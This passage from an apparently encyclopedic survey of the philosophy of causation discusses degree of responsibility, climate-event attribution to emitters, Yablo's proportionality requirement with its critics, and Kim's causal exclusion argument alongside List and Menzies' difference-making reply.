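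*degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)*

Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If Mr B wins 6–5, each vote for him is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and the degree is 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any given vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/6. The same calculation covers the results in between:

| Result | Other votes that must change | Degree for each majority voter | Total for the majority |
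|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10–1 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The number measures how close a contribution was to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They suggest using it to assess how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a component with a degree of 1 would by itself change the outcome.

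The degree of responsibility does not measure anyone's share of the result. If it did, the totals in the last column would all be 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that it is not a probability either, although it lies between 0 and 1. Uncertainty enters only through a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) defines as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believes. Suppose ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

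The measure also doesn't depend on how many others were decisive. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred people on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Nor does it reflect the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but this looks like a slip. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both degrees should be 1.

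They propose to account for size by giving each variable a weight. A contributor's degree is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest weight of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the contributor. In their porch example, nothing else has to change, so both people still get a degree of 1. The weighting makes a difference if the porch can bear only 90 pounds, because either person's load is then enough for the collapse, and the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1.

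Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses a related idea to defend individualism about very small contributions. An act can make an outcome more secure, that is, further from not happening, even if the outcome would have occurred anyway. When Mr B wins 11–0, six voters would have to switch for him to lose. If one of them had voted for his opponent, only five more would have to switch. On this view, each vote contributed to his victory, and a single drive in a petrol car is one of the many causes of climate change.

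### Effects that grow and effects that happen by chance

Part of the puzzle comes from describing the effect as something that either happens or doesn't. Mr B would still have won if any one voter had switched, but his margin would have been nine instead of eleven. The simple counterfactual test works well when the effect is a quantity that grows with each contribution, because its size then depends on every contribution.

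An example in Lewis's postscripts falls between the two. A neuron fires feebly if one other neuron stimulates it and vigorously if two do. Two stimulate it, so it fires vigorously. If this is a different event from the feeble firing that one neuron would have produced, it depends on both of them. If it is the same event happening in a different manner, they overdetermine it. Lewis thinks nothing settles which description is right. But often we want to know about a threshold, such as whether a river flooded a town, and measuring the exact amount of water does not answer that question.

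Chance might help counterfactual theories handle small contributions, because a contribution can make a flood more likely without being decisive. In one of Lewis's examples, someone connects a bomb to a random device that has a low probability of setting it off, and the bomb explodes. On his probabilistic version of dependence, connecting the bomb caused the explosion, however low the probability was, because the explosion would have been far less probable otherwise.

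But the probability has to fall by a large factor, so small contributions are excluded. Suppose that forty factories together raise the probability of a flood from 1% to 5%, each adding a tenth of a percentage point. Without any one of them, the probability would have been 4.9%, which is only slightly lower. The flood therefore depends on the forty factories together but not on any single factory, just as Mr B's victory depends on the votes together but not on any single vote.

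### Heatwaves and emissions

To find out whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a heatwave, climate scientists compare how often a heatwave at least as severe occurs in the actual climate and in a simulated one in which people never emitted the gases. They don't ask whether exactly the same heatwave would have occurred without the emissions, because weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that even a ship taking a different course in 1900 would have prevented that exact heatwave.

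Let *p₁* be the probability of such a heatwave with the emissions and *p₀* the probability without them. Hannart and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events*, apply a measure from Judea Pearl's work, the probability of necessary causation:

*PN = 1 − p₀/p₁*

If *p₁* is 0.05 and *p₀* is 0.01, this is 0.8. Out of 100 possible summers, five have a severe heatwave with the emissions and one has a severe heatwave without them. If emissions never prevent a heatwave, that one summer is among the five, so four of the five would not have had a heatwave without the emissions. If heatwaves with and without the emissions were instead statistically independent, that proportion would be 0.99, because only 1% of summers without emissions have a heatwave.

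Lewis rejects this way of thinking about events that are truly a matter of chance. In the postscripts he considers an effect that had a probability of 88% with its cause and would have had a probability of 3% without it. An objector says that the effect would probably not have happened without the cause, with a probability of 97%, and so there is only a 97% probability that the cause was one. Lewis replies that this assumes a hidden fact about whether the effect would have happened without the cause, when there is only a 3% chance that it would have. On his view the emissions simply are a cause of the heatwave, provided that a fall from 5% to 1% is large enough. If the weather is deterministic and the probabilities reflect our ignorance of its details, there is a fact about whether the emissions were necessary for a given summer's heatwave, and 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the probability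 that they were.

Two studies from 2025 connect heat to individual fossil-fuel producers. Callahan and Mankin, in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, simulate the climate with all historical emissions and then without one company's. They then estimate how much the company's emissions raised temperatures on the hottest days in each region, and how much this reduced economic growth. They estimate that Chevron's emissions caused losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Because these losses increase with the heat, removing one company's emissions reduces them by a measurable amount.

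In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille and colleagues study 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers. They find that climate change made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. By the formula above, these correspond to probabilities of necessary causation of 0.95 and 0.995. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change, and each producer's emissions alone were enough to make between 16 and 53 of them possible.

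The measured effect of one producer's emissions can depend on whether we add them to a preindustrial climate or remove them from the actual one. Suppose that two producers are equally responsible for all the warming, and that the probability of a heatwave is 1% with neither, 2% with one and 5% with both. Adding either producer to the preindustrial climate raises the probability by one percentage point, but removing either from the actual climate lowers it by three. Neither figure is half of the total increase of four points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Chockler and Halpern mention as a possible refinement of their own measure, averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. Here it gives each producer two points, so the shares add up to the total, but each share averages the answers to two different counterfactual questions.

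The figures from Quilcaille and colleagues also imply widespread overdetermination. If each of 180 producers emitted enough to make at least 16 heatwaves possible, there are at least 2,880 producer-heatwave pairs. Only about a quarter of the 213 heatwaves were virtually impossible without climate change, so each of these had, on average, more than fifty producers that could have made it possible by themselves. If any one of those producers had emitted nothing, the others would still have made the heatwave possible.

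## How much detail a cause should carry

An event can also seem to have too many causes because we can describe a single cause in more or less detail. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things. She pecks at a scarlet target. We could say that she pecked because the target was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured. "Red" seems the best answer. "Scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target, and "coloured" that she would have pecked at a blue one.

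The simple counterfactual test does not single out "red" as the cause. If we make the smallest change that stops the target from being scarlet, it may become crimson, and Sophie still pecks. But Lewis's theory requires us to remove the scarlet completely, without replacing it with another shade of red. Sophie then does not peck, so "scarlet" passes the test along with "red". For this reason, Harbecke (2021) concludes in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept* that the counterfactual theory does not by itself settle how much detail a cause should have. In 1992, Yablo had proposed an additional requirement called proportionality, which says that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect needs.

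### Required and enough

Yablo treats presenting a scarlet target, presenting a red target and presenting a coloured target as three events in the same place at the same time. Each has different requirements for occurring. If the target had been crimson, the presentation of a red target would still have occurred, but the presentation of a scarlet one would not.

One event is a weakening of another if its conditions of occurrence are strictly less demanding, and the more demanding event is then a strengthening of it. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, uses these terms to state a simplified version of Yablo's definition. An event *c* is *required* for *e* if and only if, for every weakening *c⁻* of *c*:

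*O(c⁻) ∧ ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e)*

And *c* is *enough* for *e* if and only if, for every strengthening *c⁺* of *c*:

*O(c) ∧ ¬O(c⁺) □→ O(e)*

A cause is proportional to its effect if it is both required and enough.

| The target's being ... | Required for the peck? | Enough for the peck? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | No, because she would have pecked at another shade of red | Yes |
| red | Yes, because she would not have pecked at another colour | Yes, because any shade of red would have done |
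| coloured | Yes | No, because she would not have pecked at a blue target |

### Matching changes in cause and effect

Woodward's version uses variables instead of events. McDonald quotes Woodward's 2010 definition in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*. Under this definition, the cause should give accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur. The cause should also give no other information, so that different states of the cause always correspond to different states of the effect.

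Suppose the effect variable is whether Sophie pecks. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both conditions, because switching between them always changes whether she pecks. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" is inaccurate, because she pecks at some targets that are not scarlet, such as crimson ones, but not at others, such as blue ones. A variable with a separate value for every shade is accurate but contains idle differences, because changing the target from taupe to cyan doesn't change whether she pecks.

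*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* also describes a version that comes in degrees. A cause is too specific to the extent that the effect is probable without it, and too general to the extent that the effect is improbable with it. Suppose the target could have been any of 100 equally likely shades, 20 of them red. "Scarlet" is too specific because the probability of a peck is still 19 in 99, or about 19%, if the target is not scarlet. If it is not red, the probability is zero. "Coloured" is too general because the probability of a peck is only 20% if the target is coloured. If only two of the 100 shades were red, the probability of a peck without scarlet would be about 1%, and "scarlet" would be almost as good as "red". The right amount of detail therefore depends on what else the target might have been.

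### Proportionality as a condition on causation

Some philosophers, including Strevens, and List and Menzies, make proportionality a condition on causation itself. On this view, the target's being scarlet did not cause Sophie the pigeon to peck. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) attributes that verdict to Yablo, but *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* denies that he made proportionality a general requirement. He wrote only that the more proportional of two candidate causes is normally preferable.

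One argument for requiring proportionality is that it prevents overdetermination. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and also because he drank a lethal poison. If these are two causes and each was sufficient, his death was overdetermined, and so was nearly every other event. Proportionality lets only one of them count as a cause. This argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Schaffer that overdetermination is everywhere already. Yablo used the same reasoning to argue that a pain, and not the exact brain state that realises it, makes someone flinch.

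A further argument for proportionality is that it breaks some causal chains that would wrongly link one event to another. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes a detonator with his left, and a bomb explodes. The bite seems to be a cause of his pushing the detonator with his left hand, and without that push there would have been no explosion, yet the bite did not cause the explosion. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports McDonnell's solution, which is that the terrorist's pushing the detonator *with his left hand* was too specific to be a cause of the explosion. The cause was his pushing it at all, which the bite did not bring about.

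This does not work for every bad chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. His ducking arguably has the right level of detail to be a cause of his survival. The boulder caused him to duck, but it is odd to say that it caused him to survive.

### Hemlock, rocks and tickling

The main objection to the requirement is that it makes many ordinary claims false. If Socrates had drunk some other lethal poison, he would still have died, so his drinking hemlock was not required for his death. Drinking a lethal poison may not have been required either, since he could have done something else fatal. As Touborg points out, we would then have to replace an informative claim with the statement that Socrates died because he did something fatal.

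The requirement also gives the wrong result when Suzy's rock breaks a window just before Billy's arrives. If someone had thrown a rock but Suzy had not, the window would still have broken. So her throw was not required, and the proportional cause is that somebody threw a rock. On this view, neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's was a cause, so theories of preemption have nothing to explain.

Looking for a less specific cause can also lead to very strange ones. Sophie would have pecked if someone had given her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so presenting a red target was not required. By Yablo's definition, a better candidate is that she either saw a red target or received one of these other stimuli. Franklin-Hall, who gives this example, complains that such high-level causes induce "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

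The other half of the definition causes trouble too. A red target would not have made Sophie peck if she had been wearing a blindfold, and some physically possible red targets would eject a particle fast enough to kill her. Strictly speaking, then, a red target is not enough, and we would have to cite a normal red target and the absence of a blindfold.

Yablo later suggested trading proportionality off against naturalness, roughly how well a description matches real divisions in nature. This would count against the cause that includes tickling, but "a lethal poison" seems no less natural than "hemlock". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* raises another difficulty. Suppose a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow things, and physicists discover that all red and yellow things, and nothing else, reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon cannot detect. "Red or yellow" would then be a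 natural category, but this would not make it a better explanation of why the pigeon pecked at a red target.

Woodward recommends using separate variables for things we can manipulate separately. McDonald adds that if two things could happen together, they should not be alternative values of one variable. Someone could tickle Sophie while showing her a red target, so the tickling needs its own variable. If we hold the variables for tickling, food and electrical stimulation at "none", whether she pecks depends on whether the target is red. This is a good answer for modellers, but they have to know which possible causes to separate.

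### Scarlet or cyan

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account either goes too far, as it does with the tickling, or fails to prefer coarse causes to fine ones. Her example of the second problem is a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". It gives accurate information, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. It also contains no idle differences, because switching between them always changes whether she pecks. The variable is therefore as proportional, by Woodward's 2010 definition, as one with the values "red" and "not red".

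The argument works equally well with the finest possible descriptions. Suppose a variable has two values, one for the exact arrangement of every particle in the actual target and the other for the exact arrangement of every particle in some cyan target. Sophie pecks at the actual target but not at the cyan one, so this variable is proportional too.

McDonald replies that a variable should cover every relevant possibility. A target could be beige or olive green, but the variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" doesn't cover these colors.

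| Values of the variable | Accurate? | No idle differences? | Covers every colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, not red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet, cyan | Yes | Yes | No |
| A value for every shade | Yes | No | Yes |

The relevant possibilities can vary. If the target came from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, "scarlet" and "cyan" would cover all of them, and McDonald accepts that the target's being scarlet would then be a proportional cause. McDonald uses the same idea to defend proportionality as a condition on causation. When people say that hemlock killed Socrates, they have in mind the alternative that he drank no hemlock, not that he drank something else just as deadly.

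Woodward also changed his definition in response to such criticisms. On his later version, one choice of variable is more proportional than another to the extent that it lets us describe what the effect depends on without falsehood or omission. "Scarlet" and "cyan" now do worse than "red" and "not red", because they leave out how Sophie responds to every other colour. But Woodward no longer objects to distinctions that make no difference to the effect, so the variable with a value for every shade does as well as "red" and "not red". So would an exact physical description of the target, together with a rule for which physical states make her peck.

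Christopher Hitchcock thinks this is how it should be. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he imagines hanging a picture that weighs 32 pounds on a hook that can hold only 20. Let *W* be its weight in pounds and let *F* be 1 if it falls. We can explain the fall like this:

*W = 32*

*F := 1 if W > 20, and 0 otherwise*

The exact weight is more specific than it needs to be to explain the fall, but the equation shows that any weight over 20 pounds would have had the same result. The exact weight also helps answer other questions, such as what it would cost to post the picture or whether a 40-pound hook would hold it, while "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for explaining what happened with this hook.

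Woodward accepted the point but denied that it makes proportionality useless. The pressure of a thin gas depends, to a very good approximation, on its temperature and volume, so an explanation of the pressure can leave out each molecule's position and momentum. His later version thus permits coarse causes without favouring them over fine ones. This is much weaker than the claim about Sophie, that "red" is better than "scarlet".

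### A virtue of explanations

Woodward had never made proportionality a condition on causation. On his theory, the target's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck, because an intervention that made it cyan would have stopped her. Its being red also caused her to peck, and citing the red explains more. This view keeps the ordinary claim about Socrates true. But if proportionality is not a condition on causation, it cannot rule out overdetermination or show that the dog's bite was not a cause of the explosion.

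Others think proportionality concerns only what is appropriate to say. Thomas Bontly appeals to the rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If someone mentions that the target was scarlet, listeners assume that the exact shade mattered. But Cei Maslen doubts that the more specific claim always gives more information. If causes are sufficient for their effects, calling red the cause implies that any red target would have worked, while calling scarlet the cause does not. Maslen suggests instead that the claim about scarlet is true, because the target's being scarlet *rather than cyan* made Sophie peck, but misleading, because it suggests a contrast with other shades of red.

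### Causation relative to a domain of events

Touborg keeps proportionality as a condition on causation and makes causation relative to a domain, the set of events under consideration. We test whether a cause is required or enough by comparing it only with its weakenings and strengthenings in the domain. If the domain contains Socrates' drinking hemlock but none of its weakenings, such as his drinking a lethal poison, then his drinking hemlock is required for his death. If the domain contains both, only his drinking a lethal poison is a cause. The two are never both causes relative to the same domain, so his death was not overdetermined.

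Context usually settles which domain is relevant. According to Touborg, listeners adjust the domain so that what a speaker says is true, much as they accept that Tom has a sister when he says his sister is meeting him at the station.

Touborg's view explains a puzzle that Maslen raised. A platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kg, and someone puts 1,600 kg on it. The claim that the weight's being 1,600 kg caused the collapse sounds fine until someone suggests that the cause was its being more than 1,000 kg. The suggestion enlarges the domain, which makes the original claim false. An engineer who wants to prevent another collapse has reason to prefer the larger domain, while a historian of Socrates' death may prefer a smaller one that shows how he actually died.

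The proposal may accept too many causal claims. The target's being coloured is proportional to Sophie's peck relative to a domain that contains its being coloured but not its being red or scarlet. If listeners adjust the domain to suit the speaker, they should accept that she pecked because the target was coloured. Touborg allows them to refuse when the domain would serve their purposes badly. But then whether the claim is true depends partly on whether listeners accept it, which is far from Lewis's theory.

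### Which level people prefer

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo review some psychological evidence about how much detail people want. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021) found that people sometimes prefer higher-level claims about the cause of a particular event to the most specific ones. Johnson and Keil (2014) found that people prefer explanations at the same level as what is being explained.

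Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked some participants to explain why items belonged to their categories. These participants were more likely than a control group to rely on a single factor that accounted for most cases, rather than a disjunction that accounted for all of them. This suggests that people will give up some accuracy to avoid a disjunctive explanation, which may be why the one about tickling sounds bad.

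People's preference for "red" over "scarlet" is compatible with all the views described here, so none of this settles whether proportionality is a condition on causation. To choose between the views, an experimenter would have to find out whether people think the claim about scarlet is false, or true but unhelpful.

Kinney and Lombrozo also suspect that people want less detail than proportionality recommends. Suppose that smoking 20 cigarettes a day of one brand is slightly more likely to cause lung cancer than smoking 20 of another. A variable that distinguishes the brands gives more information about the risk, but someone who just wants to avoid cancer only needs to know not to smoke. As of 2021, Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no experiment that directly tested whether people simplify general causal claims in this way. Woodward replied that people probably do trade some information for simplicity,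 but he doubted that there is one correct way to do so.

### Irrelevant detail and irrelevant parts

The bombing of Guernica plus the implosion of a distant planet also contains more than its effect needs, so proportionality might rule it out as a cause. Harbecke argues that excess detail and excess parts are separate problems. He calls a cause vertically proportional if it has the same degree of detail as its effect, and horizontally proportional if it is sufficient for the effect and contains nothing redundant. In his example, a guest at a party knocks over a glass of wine with his hand.

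| Cause | Effect | Right amount of detail? | No redundant parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement of his hand | The glass tips over | Yes | Yes |
| The movements of all the guests | The glass tips over | Yes | No |
| The movement of his hand | The exact microscopic state of the tipping glass | No | Yes |
| The exact microscopic state of all the guests | The glass tips over | No | No |

Since every combination is possible, neither kind of proportionality implies the other.

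Yablo's full definition has two more conditions, roughly that the effect would not have occurred without the cause and would have occurred with it. These do not exclude the planet's implosion, though Harbecke suggests they could exclude redundant parts. By Harbecke's own supplementation law, Guernica would have survived if the sum of the bombing and the implosion had not occurred, and it would certainly have been destroyed if the sum had occurred.

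The condition that a cause be required for its effect seems more promising. The sum occurs only if the bombing does, so the bombing is a weakening of the sum. If the bombing had occurred without the sum, because the planet stayed whole, the town would still have been destroyed, so the sum is not required for the destruction. The same is true of the sum of the bombing and a coin's landing heads in Lisbon, so it no longer matters how hard the irrelevant part is to remove.

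However, if sums can compete with their parts, some ordinary causes also fail. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* considers a rock that someone throws at a window. The throw is a weakening of the sum of the throw and the rock's hitting the window. If the throw had occurred but the rock had missed, the window would not have broken, so the throw was not enough. One way to avoid this is to compare only events that occupy the same region of space and time. The throw can then be a cause, but the bombing no longer competes with the sum, because the sum also occupies a region in a distant galaxy.

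Yablo's generous view of events supplies another competitor for the sum, an event that occupies both regions but could have occurred without the implosion. This event is a weakening of the sum, and if it had occurred without the sum, the town would still have been destroyed, so the sum is not required. But the event still includes the region where the planet implodes, so proportionality has made the implosion inessential to the cause without removing it.

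Woodward's version does no better. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example of the claim that Sophie pecked because she saw a red target and black holes exist. Black holes exist in all the relevant alternatives, so this conjunction is true in exactly the alternatives where the target is red, and it matches her pecking just as well as the target's being red does. The planet's implosion can be added to the bombing in the same way, provided that the planet implodes in all the relevant alternatives.

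Proportionality is more helpful when the surplus is more of the same thing. In the 1,000-bomb case, the fact that all 1,000 fell is too specific, while the fact that at least 400 fell is both necessary and sufficient for the town's destruction. The destruction then has one cause, instead of the vast number that Halpern's definition gives it. But this cause is coarse. It could be realised in an enormous number of ways, and it does not include any particular bomb.

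## Whether fine-grained physical causes leave coarse causes anything to do

The fall of those particular 1,000 bombs realised the fact that at least 400 bombs fell. Their fall was already enough to destroy the town, so it is unclear what the coarse fact adds. The same question arises for the temperature of a room and the motions of its molecules, but philosophers have mostly discussed it for minds and brains. For example, Jennie reaches for a peach because she wants one, but something in her brain is already enough to move her arm.

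### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if coarse states are distinct from their realisers, they have no causal work left to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out the problem as four principles that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together:

1. Some events, including pieces of behaviour, have mental causes.
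2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.

The first principle implies that Jennie's desire caused her to reach. The second implies that her reaching also had a sufficient physical cause, presumably in her brain. The third implies that these causes are distinct, and the fourth allows only one of them. Since the second principle guarantees the physical cause, the desire cannot be a cause of her reaching.

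Philosophers usually support the second principle by appealing to conservation laws in physics and to neuroscience's success in tracing behaviour to the brain. The third rests largely on the fact that different physical states can realise the same mental state. For example, a human and a shark can both be hungry for fish, although their brains are doing different things.

The exception in the fourth principle covers cases where two independent processes lead to the same effect, such as a house that burns down because someone drops a lit match just as lightning strikes. Jennie's desire is not independent of its realiser, so Kim does not count her reaching as overdetermined. Someone who agrees with Schaffer that overdetermination is everywhere might object that the two halves of a rock aren't independent either, yet both help to break a window. Kim could answer that each half brings its own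 mass and momentum, while the desire adds no force to what the brain already supplies.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to minds, so if it works, it also rules out temperatures, droughts and interest rates as causes, unless they are identical to their realisers.

### The monkey's intention

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, complain that people argue about exclusion without first saying what causation is. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference to its effect, and test the fourth principle on an experiment with monkeys.

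Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for particular targets. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate, so many different firing patterns can realise an intention to reach for a given target. Suppose that a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so, and that a firing pattern called N₁₁ realises the intention. Did the intention cause the reaching, or did N₁₁?

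According to List and Menzies, the presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if both of these are true:

*F is present □→ G is present* and *F is absent □→ G is absent*

These conditions resemble Lewis's two conditions for causal dependence. On Lewis's theory, the first is automatically true whenever *F* and *G* are both actually present, because Lewis assumes that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. List and Menzies drop this assumption, which logicians call strong centring, and allow other worlds to tie with the actual one. The first condition then requires *G* to be present in every tied world where *F* is present.

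They need this change to exclude causes that are not specific enough. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, the possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking more than 50 mg should not count as what made the difference, since 100 mg would have done nothing. But the first condition is true on Lewis's rule, because the patient did take more than 50 mg and did recover. The condition is false if a world where the patient takes 100 mg counts as equally as close as the actual world. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second condition if the patient might otherwise have taken 200 mg. Taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions.

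List and Menzies also give independent reasons for the change. Lewis himself gave some similarities no weight, so a world that differs from ours only in those respects should arguably tie with ours for closeness. Adding a condition to the "if" part of a true counterfactual can normally make the counterfactual false, as the power cut did with Nora's kettle, but under Lewis's rule this can never happen when everything in the "if" part is true. List and Menzies think this is a problem for planning, because we often have to reason before we know which conditions will be true.

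### Which level makes the difference

Three worlds are enough to show how their account works. In the actual world, pattern N₁₁ realises the monkey's intention, and the monkey reaches. In the second world, a different pattern, N₁₂, realises the same intention. In the third, the monkey lacks the intention and does not reach. The distances below are invented, and only their order matters. A world at distance 0 is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

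| Does the monkey reach in the N₁₂ world? | Distance of the N₁₂ world | Distance of the world with no intention | What makes a difference to the reaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 2 | Only the intention |
| No | 1 | 2 | The intention and N₁₁ |
| No | 0 | 2 | Only N₁₁ |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | The intention and N₁₁ |

In the first row, the monkey has the intention and reaches in the actual world, but does not reach in the closest world where it lacks the intention. The intention therefore makes a difference. N₁₁ meets the first condition but fails the second, because in the closest world without N₁₁, the monkey has N₁₂ instead and still reaches. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion because the coarse cause excludes the fine one, the reverse of what we would expect from Kim's argument.

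In the second row, the intention passes for the same reasons as before. But now, in the closest world without N₁₁, the monkey has the intention and fails to reach, so N₁₁ passes too. Both levels make a difference, which violates Kim's principle even when it is restated in terms of difference-makers instead of sufficient causes. In the third row, the N₁₂ world ties with the actual one, so in some of the closest worlds where the monkey has the intention, it does not reach. The intention therefore fails the first condition and only N₁₁ makes a difference, which is upwards exclusion. If the monkey would have reached anyway, perhaps because a trainer was about to pull its arm, neither level makes a difference.

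List and Menzies prove general conditions for these results:

- Only the coarse state makes a difference if it meets both conditions, and the effect still occurs in some of the closest worlds without the actual realiser where the coarse state is present.
- Both make a difference if the coarse state meets both conditions, and the effect occurs in none of those worlds.
- Only the realiser makes a difference if it meets both conditions, and at least one of two further things is true. Either the effect is missing from some of the closest worlds where the coarse state has another realiser, or it occurs in some of the closest worlds without the coarse state, and these are further away than the closest worlds without the realiser.

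So whether one level excludes the other depends on the case, and we can't settle it by logic alone. List and Menzies think that coarse causes in the sciences usually resemble the first row, because people expect a causal claim to stay true when the circumstances change slightly. They cite two of Lewis's examples. In the first, shooting someone at point-blank range would kill them in almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a letter that wins one candidate a job, so a rival moves to another city and marries there, and one of the rival's descendants eventually dies. The death depends on the letter, but so many small changes would have broken the connection that we hesitate to call the letter a cause.

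Downwards exclusion does not have to conflict with the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, because N₁₁ can be sufficient for the reaching without making a difference to it.

A different objection, from Kim, is that mental causation requires causes to produce their effects, and that production is stronger than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly, and that it can't just be sufficiency. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause. This shows that sufficiency is too weak, but Kim could say that production also needs a physical process, like the one that runs from the monkey's neurons to its muscles. On that view the intention still isn't a cause, and the dispute is over whether causation is dependence or production.

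### Discs, taxis and bets

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that their account counts too many fine-grained states as causes. Suppose scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw one at random, and show it to Sophie, the pigeon who pecks only at red things. They draw the crimson disc and she pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So the disc's being crimson makes a difference to her pecking, and so does its being red. This is the last row of the table, where the closest world without the realiser is also a world without the coarse state. Jäger thinks the exact shade is as superfluous here as it would be if the box had been full of red discs.

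That verdict is disputable, because McDonald accepts that a target's being scarlet is a proportional cause of a peck if the only alternative is cyan, and the box is a very similar case. But the objection shows that List and Menzies's result depends on what else was in the box, which seems to have little to do with how Sophie's desire to peck relates to her neurons.

A more serious problem is that nothing settles which worlds tie with the actual one for closeness. Suppose you wave for a taxi. You intended to wave for a taxi, so you also intended to wave. If you wave for a taxi in all the tied worlds, both intentions make a difference to whether you wave for a taxi. If the tied worlds also include one where you intend to wave to a friend instead, only the intention to wave for a taxi makes a difference. If they also include one where you intend to wave for a taxi but a sudden weakness stops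 you, neither intention does.

Jäger argues that in ordinary speech people don't use counterfactuals in the way List and Menzies need. Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked a switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on, but Beth refuses to pay, saying that the cable is brittle, the bulb is loose, and the light would have stayed off in some very similar situations. Nobody would accept this excuse. Anna won the bet when she flicked the switch and the light came on, as Lewis's rule implies.

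Jäger therefore returns to Lewis's rule and uses a version of Yablo's conditions instead. A cause must still be required and enough for its effect, but he ignores strange disjunctive events, such as the target's being red or having a worm attached. He takes "enough" to mean that no more specific event is required. On these definitions, a coarse state and its realiser can never both cause the same effect. If the coarse state is enough, its realiser is not required and so is not a cause. This restores exclusion, but the cause is often the coarse state, since Jäger denies that every physical effect has a microphysical cause.

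A red target alone is not enough for Sophie to peck, as on Yablo's own version. Jäger accepts that a whole cause is a long conjunction of conditions and suggests counting its parts as contributing causes.

### A defence that excludes too much

List and Menzies, like Jäger, rely on proportionality to deny that the realiser is a cause. McDonnell (2016), in *Causal exclusion and the limits of proportionality*, argues that anyone who does this must also reject ordinary causes. Suppose N₁₁ did not cause the monkey to reach, on the grounds that another pattern would have had the same effect. Then a dog's bark did not cause a baby to wake, because any loud noise would have woken it.

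List and Menzies could say that no other loud noise was about to occur, so the bark made a difference. But then they need a reason to think that another realiser *was* about to replace N₁₁. McDonnell points out that their examples don't specify whether one was, just as the story of the dog doesn't specify whether another noise was about to occur. Woodward, whose theory they claim to follow, saw no reason to suppose that a different realiser would replace the first unless some back-up mechanism guaranteed it.

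Preemption makes the difficulty worse. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window, and if she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have. Proportionality again favours the fact that some child threw the rock, rather than the fact that Suzy did, as the cause. List and Menzies could try Lewis's method and trace a chain from her throw to the rock's position in mid-air, and from there to the breaking. Each link might be proportional, but the throw would still be too specific for the breaking. Proportional causation would then not be transitive, so the chain would not make her throw a cause.

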